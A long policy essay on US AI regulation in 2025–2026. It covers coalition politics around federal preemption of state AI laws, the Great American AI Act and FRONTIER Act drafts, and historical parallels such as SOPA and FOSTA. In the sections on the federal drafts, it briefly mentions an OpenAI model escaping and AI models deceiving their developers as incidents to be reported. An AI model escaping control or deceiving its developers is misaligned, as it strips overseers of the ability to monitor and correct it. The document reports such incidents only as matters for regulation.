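OpenAI had more success with an offer to a single organization, Common Sense Media. The group had helped sponsor a strict California chatbot bill, which OpenAI's lobbyists opposed and Governor Newsom vetoed in October 2025, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense Media then planned to take stricter rules directly to California's voters, and OpenAI prepared a rival ballot measure that mostly repeated existing law. Both measures provided that whichever got more "yes" votes would prevail, CalMatters reported.

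On January 9, 2026, they merged the two into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, a proposed amendment to the state constitution. Companies would have had to estimate users' ages, give parents controls, and stop chatbots from making children emotionally dependent or simulating romance with them. The measure would also have banned advertising targeted at children (Common Sense Media (2026)). It would have required risk assessments and audits, and the attorney general would have enforced it, according to SecurityBrief US's *OpenAI backs California ballot bid on youth AI safety* (2026).

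MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reported on its news pages that Common Sense Media had given up two parts of its original proposal: a ban on cellphones in schools and a right for families to sue AI companies when chatbots caused harm. Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, said he did not want to confuse voters with competing measures. With the agreement, his organization also avoided an expensive campaign against a much richer opponent.

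Two other advocacy groups, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy and Tech Oversight California, said the agreement would shield companies from accountability (LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*). In March a coalition that included child-safety advocates and EPIC (2026), a privacy group, asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. The coalition objected that the measure's protections were too narrow, that it limited families' ability to sue, and that it let a company accused of harming children write the rules. By then, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations of teenagers who used ChatGPT.

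The sponsors had said they might drop the measure if legislators acted, and the legislature then passed SB 1119. Unlike the merged measure, that law lets injured children and their parents sue. This suggests the critics were right that California could get more than OpenAI had offered, though the ballot campaign may have put useful pressure on the legislature.

Common Sense Media did not trade away frontier laws, because the measure dealt with children's use of AI and nothing in its announced terms would have overridden SB 53. The episode does show, however, that an AI company can make a separate deal with a leading member of the coalition. The resulting quarrel, mainly about families' right to sue, set child-safety advocates against one another.

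### Should child-safety groups take such a deal?

Child-safety organizations have a good case for accepting the offer. They owe their first loyalty to children and to the parents who support their work, and who want the protections on offer. The Senate passed KOSA 91–3 in 2024, but the bill died in the House, so advocates have reason to fear that another chance will not come soon. A federal law would also protect children in states such as Utah, where a chatbot bill failed in 2026. In a poll commissioned by the American Principles Project, 83% of Americans supported age verification in app stores.

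If child-safety groups accepted such an exemption, frontier-safety advocates could hardly call it a betrayal, since they have promised those groups little. Some frontier-safety advocates might themselves accept a federal frontier standard that overrode state laws their allies cared about. It would be odd to expect bereaved parents to give up a law that might save children's lives to protect a reporting rule about model weights, especially if the state's ability to enforce that rule is already weak.

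The main argument against accepting is that products change faster than federal law. KOSA deals mainly with online platforms, so advocates at the White House had to ask for a separate bill on chatbots. If federal law is a ceiling, states cannot go beyond it to respond to the next product that harms children. One person interviewed by The Daily Signal preferred a federal floor because states would be "way more nimble" in answering parents' concerns.

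Child-safety groups would also have less help in later fights. Suppose they accept a federal law in exchange for states losing their frontier and labor laws, and two years later the industry asks Congress to weaken the federal law's duty of care. The unions and frontier-safety advocates who lost in the first deal would have no laws of their own to defend, and little reason to spend money or favors defending child-safety rules. A new administration could also decline to enforce the federal law, and states might have no power to step in.

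Whether child-safety groups should accept such a deal depends on how far the preemption reaches. If a strong federal law replaced only weaker state laws on the same subject, they would give up little, and accepting would be sensible. The broad version presented in June would have been a bad deal for them, even ignoring its effect on their allies, because it put state chatbot protections at risk without guaranteeing a federal replacement.

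### How firm the alliance has been

Child-safety groups have so far refused or delayed every federal offer that would have weakened state AI laws broadly. Some did so despite pressure from allies. In 2025 Common Sense Media opposed the Senate compromise even though it had worked with the amendment's sponsors for years on children's online safety. But self-interest is enough to explain these decisions, since each offer threatened state laws the groups had backed.

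A better test would be an offer that kept every state child-safety law, added a strong federal one and overrode only state laws on frontier AI. The White House's March framework came closest, because it would have barred states from regulating AI development while the order behind it protected state child-safety laws. Just after the framework's release, conservatives and child-safety advocates launched the Alliance for a Better Future. This is an encouraging sign for frontier-safety advocates, but the framework was only a set of recommendations, and the new group did not have to turn down a bill that was about to pass.

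At least one child-safety group has also begun to act on catastrophic risk. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) describes a November 2026 lawsuit over biological weapons and cyberattacks, which the Heat Initiative joined. Suing over bioweapons does not obviously help the group pass its own bills, so it is better evidence of commitment to reducing catastrophic risk than opposing preemption would be. But this is only one group, and it did not have to give up a law it wanted in order to join the lawsuit.

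Cochrane's condition may protect frontier laws more reliably than solidarity does. If federal law may override state law only on subjects where it provides protections of its own, Congress cannot override SB 53 in exchange for passing a child-safety law. Conservative advocates can insist on this condition without taking a view on frontier models. But Congress could still override SB 53 with a federal frontier law, and advocates who agree on the condition could disagree about whether that law was strong enough.

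## Why did much of the coalition oppose a federal frontier safety bill in 2026?

Most of the offers that child-safety groups resisted in 2025 and early 2026 contained little or nothing on frontier models. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published one that covered them, the Great American AI Act. It would have placed stronger duties on frontier developers than any state had, and barred states from regulating AI model development for three years. The text was a discussion draft, which members publish for comment before introducing a bill. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats supported it, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

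In the hypothetical legislature, an industry that offered only a federal frontier standard won over the smallest bloc but fell one vote short. The actual 2026 draft bill made much the same offer, and most of the coalition that had defeated the 2025 moratorium opposed it.

### What the draft would have required

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have written CAISI into law and authorized $100 million a year for it in fiscal years 2027 to 2029. CAISI had $15 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Congress would still have had to appropriate the authorized money separately. But the bill would also have let CAISI charge fees to auditors and large developers, and pay technical experts as much as the vice president earns.

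The draft would have required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework much like the one California requires, and to report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days. Its list of incidents was better than California's because it included any theft of a frontier model's weights and any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. It would have covered a quiet theft by a foreign spy and OpenAI's escaped model. However, Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that it left out models that deceive their developers. A violation could have cost up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could have chosen to receive the reports and enforce the rules themselves.

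The draft went furthest beyond state law on auditing. Illinois's auditors will check whether a company follows its own framework. Under the draft, independent organizations licensed by CAISI would also have judged every six months whether the framework and the company's safeguards were adequate. Safeguards counted as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This standard is loose, since someone who expects AI to cure cancer could accept a lot of risk under it, but it would at least have required auditors to examine the danger itself.

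In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who had also criticized the 2025 Senate compromise, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, largely because it let federal agencies write detailed rules. He expects Illinois's auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble, because developers pay them and the state's law gives no agency explicit power to set standards. Under the federal draft, CAISI could have set those standards and revoked the licenses of bad auditors, and the Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. To show the need for a minimum, Bullock cites xAI's framework, which complies with California's law but describes the company's practices only in brief, general terms.

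Bullock also found gaps in the draft. A developer could be penalized for failing to hire an auditor, but it was unclear whether one could be penalized for ignoring the auditor's advice. The draft protected employees who reported violations of federal law, but not those who reported a serious danger that broke no law. Trahan's office signaled that it might fix both problems. The draft also gave no official clear power to keep a dangerous model off the market.

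The timetable was another weakness. The ban on state laws would have begun as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have had a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor, and CAISI would have had six months to set up incident reporting. For up to a year, California could not have used SB 53 to penalize a company for breaking its framework, and the federal replacement would not yet have applied. The new duties and the ban would have expired after three years, leaving time for four or five rounds of audits.

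The draft addressed some present harms. It raised penalties for fraud committed with AI and required employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor. But as Bullock noted, it had no child-safety provisions, so it gave the coalition's most popular members nothing new.

### Laws "specifically regulating" development

The draft barred states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." Development meant what a developer does before making a model available, including training it, fine-tuning it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could have kept laws of general applicability, common-law claims such as product liability, and rules on activities at or after deployment, such as how a company offers a chatbot to the public.

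Many rules can be described as regulating either development or deployment. Connecticut's ban on offering minors chatbots capable of certain harmful interactions regulates deployment, because it covers what is offered to the public. But a company that can comply only by retraining its model could argue that the law regulates development.

According to Bullock, no existing federal preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating," so courts have no firm precedent for interpreting it. The law firm DLA Piper, in *US Federal*, expected laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots to survive. Bullock thinks courts would look at what a law does in practice. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court held that federal law overrode California's ban on selling certain pork. The ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which states could not regulate. Otherwise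 a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in some other way. A court could reach the same conclusion about a state ban on selling chatbots trained in certain ways.

| State law | Reading by Trahan's office | Bullock's reading |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Replaced by federal duties | Overridden |
| California AB 2013, on disclosing training data | Overridden | Almost certainly overridden |
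| Texas TRAIGA, which bans developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material | Not named | Almost certainly overridden |
| Colorado SB 189, on automated decisions | Not named | Almost certainly overridden |
| Chatbot laws such as Idaho's | Kept where they regulate deployed products | Uncertain |
| General civil-rights, labor and consumer-privacy laws | Kept | Kept |

Even in the Texas example, general criminal laws against child sexual abuse material would still apply. But the example shows why child-safety groups were nervous about a clause that could reach well beyond the frontier laws the draft replaced.

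In *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights*, Americans for Responsible Innovation went much further than Bullock, arguing that companies can comply with rules on self-harm, discrimination or copied voices only by changing how they train a model. That is too strong, because companies can obey most of the chatbot laws now in force without retraining their models.

Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) makes a better argument, which holds even if the narrow reading is correct. AI companies could claim that almost any state AI law regulates development. A state attorney general with a small budget might then drop a case the state would have won, because it could take years. The letter notes that critics of California's strict 2025 chatbot bill had already said it would force companies to change how they trained and evaluated their models.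 Its example of self-driving car laws is weaker, since a rule on when a car may operate looks like a rule on use rather than development.

### Opposition before and after the text

Some of the opposition came before a draft was available. In a May 21 letter, Tech Oversight (2026) and more than 40 other groups urged Trahan, who had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, to end her talks with Obernolte and say publicly that she would not support any federal AI bill that preempted state law. Encode and the Future of Life Institute signed alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and groups founded by bereaved parents. The letter discussed deepfakes, social media and chatbots but not catastrophic risk, even though the talks were partly about frontier models.

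Americans for Responsible Innovation said on the day the draft came out that the bill would freeze state laws protecting children, workers and consumers (MacKenzie, in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*). Two weeks later, more than 130 groups signed the Demand Progress letter, including Common Sense Media, the Service Employees International Union and the Writers Guild of America West. They acknowledged that the draft had "some worthwhile provisions," including audit rules and enforcement by state attorneys general, but thought Congress should pass these without preemption. They wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. They said Congress should leave state laws alone until it offered much stronger protections than the states in each area it would override.

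The letter gave catastrophic risk more prominence than the coalition had in 2025, when biological weapons were last on its list of harms. The letter's first example of a rule the bill might invalidate was a ban on AI that helps users build a bioweapon. Groups focused mainly on present harms had begun to use catastrophic risk as an argument, though here they used it to oppose a bill meant to reduce that risk.

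More than 200 state legislators from 42 states also wrote to Congress (MacKenzie, *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American*). They objected that the draft would override state laws "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections." The objection was true of laws on copyright and discrimination but not of SB 53, whose main duties the draft would have made federal.

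Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan and, with Encode, Public Citizen and others, gathered thousands of petitions from Massachusetts voters. The only detailed public account of the advertisements comes from a critic, the policy analyst Anton Leicht, in *The Flood*. He writes that they linked preemption to civil-rights violations, murders and school shootings without discussing the draft's safety rules, and that one ended with images of a vigil for dead children. The group's own briefing also put frontier risk last, after civil rights, labor, children and artists.

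A year earlier, the group's president, Brad Carson, had been willing to discuss a targeted preemption of state laws in return for a federal framework. The group could reasonably argue that the draft's preemption was not targeted, since it might reach Texas's and Colorado's laws, but its advertisements attacked Trahan for a deal fairly similar to the one Carson had been open to.

Besides the coalition, the leaders of House Democrats' AI commission and some in industry opposed the draft, and many observers doubted it would get out of committee (ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*). Axios reported that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies. Even advocates who cared mainly about catastrophe had their own reasons to oppose the draft. One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according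 to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### Could the alliance have accepted any deal?

Leicht thinks the coalition can no longer accept preemption in exchange for frontier rules alone. AI safety groups joined a very broad alliance to defeat the moratorium, and he says most of its members, such as child-safety groups and unions, would never agree to that trade. Safety groups that depend on these allies therefore have to reject such deals too, even when the gains in safety are real. He worries that they will end up acting like labor unions themselves.

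Leicht admits that the draft would probably have failed anyway, but he worries more about how the campaign against Trahan will affect other politicians. A member of Congress who cares about frontier safety but disagrees with the coalition about copyright or labor might see that campaign and decide to leave AI alone. Leicht proposes funding more safety organizations with different politics, so that some would be free to support a deal like this one. He expects money for this from employees of AI developers who are about to become rich as their companies go public.

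Leicht does not name anyone the advertisements scared away, and all six of the draft's original supporters, including Trahan, sponsored its successor seven weeks later. Political groups on both sides of the AI debate also spent heavily on a New York congressional primary. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, lost the nomination despite about $19 million spent to support him. According to Leicht, this kind of spending has led congressional leaders to encourage members not to take a stand on AI at all.

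Bullock is more optimistic than Leicht about a deal. He thinks most of the AI safety community and several other groups, including child-safety advocates, would have supported the draft or stayed neutral if it had clearly overridden only the three state frontier laws it replaced. They therefore disagree about whether the coalition objected to preemption in general or to how much this draft would preempt.

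The May letter supports Leicht's view, because its signatories rejected any preemption before seeing the wording. The June letter gives some support to Bullock's, because its signatories set a demanding condition for giving up state laws. Conservative child-safety advocates also told reporters that month that they could accept preemption limited to subjects the federal law covered. Bullock's view seems more plausible for child-safety groups, which would lose little if Congress overrode only SB 53 and the laws modeled on it. Unions and consumer groups may worry more that one narrow preemption would make the next one easier.

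Bullock nonetheless thought the draft would do more harm than good as written. His main concern was that it would block laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as models became more dangerous and the political obstacles to regulating them weakened. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so the country might have been stuck with a framework designed for the models of 2026. He also thought it made no political sense for the bill to override child-safety laws that had powerful supporters while offering those supporters nothing on child safety.

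### Did waiting bring better terms?

The coalition's answer to Leicht, which he presents fairly, is that it gains by waiting, because Congress will have to offer more in return for preemption as states pass more laws and voters worry more about AI. The offers had already improved by June 2026. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, which offered no safety rules in return. His 2026 draft covered a narrower set of laws, lasted three years instead of ten, and included audits.

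On July 23, he and Trahan introduced the frontier part of the June draft as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), with several changes.

| Subject | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Models that deceive their developer | Not listed as an incident | Reportable if they show materially higher catastrophic risk |
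| Risk from internal use | A channel for reports, with no schedule | Summary every three months, or on another agreed schedule |
| Audit of compliance | Every six months, by a licensed auditor | Every year; no license needed |
| Companies whose safeguards an outsider must judge | Revenue above $500 million in the past year | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending, over three years |
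| When that judging starts | Within a year of enactment | Within a year of the first license with capacity, or 90 days after a company qualifies, if later |

The bill is stricter about reporting but weaker on independent assessment. A company with $4 billion in revenue over three years would not need an outsider to judge its safeguards, however capable its model. The bill also sets no deadline for licensing the first assessor, so an administration that disliked the assessments could delay them by not licensing anyone. The Commerce Department may raise the computing threshold that defines a frontier model but may not lower it, which could leave dangerous models uncovered if developers learn to build them with less computing power.

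The improvements suggest that state laws were raising the standard for Congress. New York and Illinois already had a 72-hour deadline, and all three state frontier laws cover deceptive models. The bill's yearly audit closely follows Illinois's, including the ban on financial ties between auditor and developer and the 30-day deadline for publishing a summary. Governor Pritzker had signed the Illinois law less than three weeks earlier. This is decent evidence for the coalition's strategy, because the June draft would have kept states from setting these examples.

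The sponsors still wanted a single national standard. In the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), they described the bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules on catastrophic risk. The bill went to two House committees the day they introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no further action.

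The biggest concession came on November 19, when Trahan proposed revisions that would preserve stricter state laws. The revisions were close to the federal floor the coalition had demanded in June. If Congress passed the bill in that form, the coalition would have been right to wait.

But Congress had not passed it, or any other federal frontier law, by early December. The SAFE AI Act was still an outline. Talks between Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had stalled, and opponents had blocked a bill to create an AI safety board. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, which should make it easier to keep preemption out of a bill. They will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Obernolte may also have less reason to support a federal law that leaves stricter state laws in force,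 since preemption was what he wanted from the deal.

By then, waiting had delayed few enforceable rules. Even if Congress had enacted the draft on the day it appeared, developers would have had until June 2027 to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. The more immediate losses were incident reporting, which would have started in December 2026, and the chance to expand CAISI. Bullock thinks expanding CAISI matters a great deal because the government cannot train regulators in a few days once an emergency begins.

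California also used the time to enact two laws in September: its registry for AI auditors and SB 1119, which requires chatbot operators to assess a chatbot's risks to children before releasing it. The June draft's definition of development included evaluating a model before deployment, so a company could have argued that federal law overrode this requirement. The draft might have blocked one of the few laws on present harms that build general oversight capacity.

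### Mythos, Fable 5 and a resignation

Events outside the coalition may better explain why Congress was discussing frontier duties. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. According to Bullock, Trahan wrote that Mythos had motivated her to support one. She was explaining her support to allies who opposed preemption, which gave her a political reason to emphasize national security, but the timing fits her account. By mid-May, news outlets were reporting on the talks.

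After months of dismissing warnings about AI and national security, the White House also changed course. Just before the draft came out, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary tests, led by the National Security Agency, of frontier models' hacking abilities. On June 12, the administration used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. In practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock took this as proof that Congress needed to act, because officials had been caught by surprise and were relying on powers designed for other purposes.

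None of this depended on parents or unions, and many of their organizations were asking Trahan to abandon the talks. The frontier duties in the June draft therefore do not seem to have come from concern about present harms. The coalition may have contributed indirectly by helping to protect state frontier laws, since Bullock found that some of the draft's transparency rules came almost word for word from SB 53. But a federal drafter could have copied SB 53 even if a moratorium had made it unenforceable.

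The coalition has a better claim to have limited preemption. In March, the White House was already asking Congress to override state rules on AI development but leave state child-safety laws alone. This request was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium, probably because two attempts at broad preemption had failed in 2025, and the coalition had fought both. Mythos cannot explain the change because it came after the request.

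The escape of OpenAI's model in July came too late to have shaped most of the FRONTIER Act, whose text is dated July 22, but it helped the sponsors make their case. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said the next day that "this is exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors."

In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month. Trahan's revisions followed in November, but the midterm elections were that month too, and the coalition had been pressing her since May. Coxon's warning might explain stronger federal duties, but it is harder to see why it would persuade her to preserve stricter state laws, as her allies had been asking.

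## What did earlier coalitions on technology leave behind?

By December 2026, the alliance that defeated the 2025 moratorium had helped to stop several federal proposals but had not passed a federal law of its own. It is too early to know whether it will. Older technology campaigns are more useful here because we can see what remained of them after the public lost interest.

| Campaign | What united it | What passed | General capacity it left |
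|---|---|---|---|
| Against SOPA and PIPA, 2012 | Fear of online censorship | Nothing; both bills died | None |
| For FOSTA, 2018 | Sex trafficking through online advertisements | A new crime and a right to sue website owners | None |
| California privacy, 2018–2020 | Companies' collection and sale of personal data | A statute, then a ballot measure | An agency that writes rules and requires audits and risk assessments |
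| EU AI Act, 2021–2024 | Harmful uses of AI, and later powerful models too | One law covering both | An office that can investigate and fine model developers |
| US drug amendments, 1962 | High drug prices, then thalidomide | Proof that a drug works before anyone can sell it | Federal control over the release of every new drug |

### SOPA's opponents after they won

The campaign most like the one against the moratorium opposed two copyright bills, the House's Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and the Senate's PROTECT IP Act (PIPA). The bills would have made search engines, internet providers, payment companies and advertising networks stop dealing with websites that infringed copyright. Hollywood, the recording industry and the US Chamber of Commerce supported them. On January 18, 2012, Wikipedia closed its site for a day in protest. More than 100,000 internet companies joined in, and 4.5 million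 people signed Google's petition that day, according to an article on the World Intermediary Liability Map, a Stanford site. Congress had dropped both bills by the end of the month.

In *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere*, Benkler, Roberts and colleagues (2013) traced the dispute over the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) through 9,757 online stories published over 17 months. They found that it drew in Tea Party activists and libertarians as well as traditional liberals and conservatives. But they were not sure that campaigners could repeat the success on other issues, partly because SOPA's opponents only had to stop one bill in a "veto-rich environment," where many people can block a law.

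A year after the protest against SOPA, The New Republic's *Why the Anti-SOPA Band Hasn't Gotten Back Together* reported that the coalition had split over almost everything else. Activists who had fought SOPA then fought a cybersecurity bill that would have given the government access to internet traffic data held by private companies. But the largest technology companies supported the bill, and so did Darrell Issa, a Republican congressman who had strongly opposed SOPA. The House passed it, but it stalled in the Senate. The activists also wanted strict privacy rules for Google and Facebook, which had been their allies against SOPA.

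Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley and another SOPA opponent, planned a bill to shorten copyright terms but doubted that the crowds would return to support it. She said the companies that profit from long copyrights would lobby, but the people who each lose a little from them would not.

The victory also made Congress nervous about internet bills. A congressional staff member working on mobile privacy said that comparing a proposal to SOPA could end the debate. The New Republic thought this nervousness was one reason Congress had not updated its 1986 law on electronic communications privacy, though it noted that Congress had passed little of anything that year. Anton Leicht fears that the advertisements against Lori Trahan will likewise teach members to avoid AI. The SOPA case gives his fear some support, but the evidence is only a handful of interviews.

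Parts of the coalition later won some policy changes. In 2014 Congress passed a narrow law letting people unlock their phones, for which several digital-rights groups had campaigned. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission adopted strong net neutrality rules, which stopped broadband companies from slowing some websites or charging them for faster delivery. Faris, Roberts and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of the Networked Public Sphere*, examined more than 15,600 stories from the previous year and concluded that online campaigning had played a pivotal part. EFF, which had also fought SOPA, was among the most prominent groups. Faris and colleagues found no other new factor that distinguished this attempt from earlier, weaker ones, though they conceded that it was hard to measure how much public pressure had influenced the commission.

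A later commission repealed the 2015 net neutrality rules, and a 2024 order that would have restored them never took effect, according to Perkins Coie's *Why FCC's Net Neutrality Rules Were Struck Down*. A federal appeals court rejected that order in January 2025. The court held that the commission had no authority under its statute to impose such rules on broadband companies, as Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025) explains. But California and Washington had passed their own laws, which largely copied the 2015 rules, and those survived because Congress had not overridden them.

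The defeat of SOPA kept site blocking out of Congress for about 13 years. Van der Sar recounts in *Rep. Issa Files Competing U.S. Pirate Site Blocking Bill* that Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren herself brought it back in January 2025 with a bill to block foreign pirate sites. In September 2026 Issa introduced a rival bill, and Lofgren merged hers with a Senate proposal whose sponsors included Marsha Blackburn. Lofgren's *Lofgren, Cline, Tillis, Coons, Blackburn, and Schiff Lead Bipartisan Bill* (2026) stresses that only a US court could order a site blocked and that internet providers could choose how to comply.

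EFF still objects (Trendacosta, 2026, *Site-Blocking Will Not Defend IP, No Matter the Bill’s Name*), but the public debate has been quieter than in 2012, according to PYMNTS. The new safeguards respond to complaints about SOPA, so the old campaign may have improved the terms. But it left no law or agency behind, and its remaining supporters had to start organizing again when two of their champions in Congress changed their minds.

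### A popular law that prosecutors hardly used

A coalition formed around a single harm can pass a law. In early 2018 the House voted 388–25 and the Senate 97–2 for FOSTA, the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act. Its main target was Backpage.com, then the largest American site for commercial sex advertisements. A Senate investigation had found that Backpage knowingly carried advertisements for trafficked children. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act had protected the site's owners from liability for what users posted.

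FOSTA removed part of that protection. It also made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution. An owner could face up to 25 years in prison for promoting the prostitution of five or more people, or for recklessly disregarding that the site contributed to sex trafficking. People injured by these more serious offenses could sue, and judges had to order restitution in the trafficking cases.

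Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs, whether victims had received any money under FOSTA. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) found that none had. By March 2021 prosecutors had used the new crime in one case, and nobody had sought restitution in it. One person had sued for damages under the same section, and a court had dismissed the suit. Justice Department officials told GAO that the law was still fairly new and that they had succeeded with older ones. From 2014 through 2020 they brought at least 11 criminal cases against people who ran such sites, mostly under racketeering and money-laundering statutes. They had already seized Backpage five days before FOSTA became law.

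The single case eventually succeeded. The owner of the website CityXGuide pleaded guilty in August 2021, and a judge later sentenced him to 97 months in prison, according to the U.S. Secret Service (2022).

The side effects are harder to determine because FOSTA and the Backpage seizure came so close together that GAO could not separate their effects. After April 2018, many site owners moved their operations abroad, and buyers and sellers scattered across many smaller sites, which made investigations harder. Backpage had generally answered legal requests for information, while a request to a foreign government could take months or years. The FBI reported in a 2019 document that its ability to identify and find victims had fallen significantly after it lost Backpage as a source.

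In *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (2022), Zeng, Smith and Danaher tested whether closing Backpage and the personals section of Craigslist had reduced crime. They compared 153 cities, expecting any effect to be largest where people had used the two sites most. They found no effect on prostitution arrests, reported trafficking cases, rapes or killings of women. Within six months, other sites had gained nearly as many advertisements and visitors as the closed ones had lost, and about three-quarters of the increase went to sites outside US jurisdiction.

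The law professor Eric Goldman goes a little too far when he presents the result as proof of failure in his commentary, *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One*. Zeng and colleagues call their count of trafficking cases limited and imperfect, and traffickers hide what they do, so they could have missed some benefit. They also studied the closure of two sites, which is not quite the same as studying the law.

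In Hacking//Hustling's survey for *Erased*, sex workers reported serious harm through the loss of income, safety and contact with one another. The survey covered 98 people who worked online and 38 who worked mainly on the street. A survey by an advocacy group cannot show how common these losses were. It also does not contradict the study of 153 cities, whose crime figures covered everyone and could have missed a change among sex workers.

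FOSTA created no office and gave nobody the power to write rules. It left behind only a crime, a right to sue and one report by auditors. It defined the offense so specifically that officials could not have used it against another online harm, even if the website or the owner's behavior was similar. The coalition got the punishment it had asked for, but prosecutors could mostly punish these owners already.

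### From a threatened ballot measure to a regulator

California's privacy campaign also began with one law and no agency. In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco real-estate developer, paid to collect enough signatures to put a privacy measure on the state ballot. The timing was good because the public had just learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. California legislators find it very hard to amend a law that voters have passed, so technology companies preferred an ordinary statute. Legislators wrote and unanimously passed one, the California Consumer Privacy Act, within about a week, and Mactaggart withdrew his measure. Common Sense Media's campaign followed a similar course in 2026, when a chatbot statute replaced its proposed ballot measure.

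The 2018 act let people see the data that companies held about them, have it deleted and stop companies from selling it. The attorney general's office had to enforce the act alongside its other work. Industry groups tried to narrow the act in 2019, and Mactaggart proposed a second ballot measure, Proposition 24. In November 2020, 56% of voters approved it.

Proposition 24 created the California Privacy Protection Agency, with a five-member board, a guaranteed budget of at least $10 million a year and the power to investigate and fine companies. It also limited legislators to amendments that further the measure's purpose. The coalition was divided, and the state's ACLU branches opposed the measure, partly because they thought it let companies charge more to people who protected their privacy.

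Two years before the release of ChatGPT, voters had also told the agency to write rules on risk assessments, cybersecurity audits and automated decisions. The agency later used that power to regulate AI without asking the legislature for a new law. It began the process in 2023, cut back its draft in May 2025 and adopted the result 5–0 that July, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). Companies have until January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions and until the end of that year, nine years after the first statute, to complete their first risk assessments, according to Foley & Lardner's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations*.

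The delay also gave companies time to lobby. In *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations*, Consumer Watchdog complained that the agency had used much less of the broad authority voters gave it than its first drafts proposed, to reduce costs for business. The group still thought Californians would have more protection than people in most states, including when software decides whether they get a loan, a job or a home. An agency that can write rules can also weaken them, but it can revisit the subject later, whereas only Congress can revisit FOSTA.

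The agency's rules do little about catastrophic risk because they exist to protect personal data. The most relevant rules require yearly cybersecurity audits. A company with a popular chatbot holds a great deal of personal data, and an auditor checking who can get into its systems may find a weakness that would also let a thief reach the model's weights. But the rules do not require the auditor to look for such a weakness.

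### How Europe's rules for uses came to cover models

The European Union went further than California by placing duties about catastrophic risk in a law that began as a response to present harms. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft regulated AI mainly by use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by governments, and put duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, lending, policing and grading exams. It contained almost nothing about general-purpose models, which can be put to thousands of uses.

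The Future of Life Institute, which had warned about human extinction for years, argued early on that the EU's AI Act should cover general-purpose models. In 2022 the French government, then chairing negotiations among the member states, proposed text to do this. The member states agreed in December 2022 to place some duties on general-purpose systems but left the details for later. ChatGPT had come out the week before and made the question much harder to postpone. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on the developers of what it called foundation models.

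People who worked on present harms also wanted this. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, which studies the effects of AI on workers and civil rights, joined dozens of researchers in urging the EU to regulate general-purpose models from the start of their development. They warned that developers would otherwise use a disclaimer to shift responsibility to whoever used the model. Their concerns included bias and the treatment of training data rather than loss of control, but the rule they wanted was close to the Future of Life Institute's. Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of two camps supporting the same duty on developers for different reasons.

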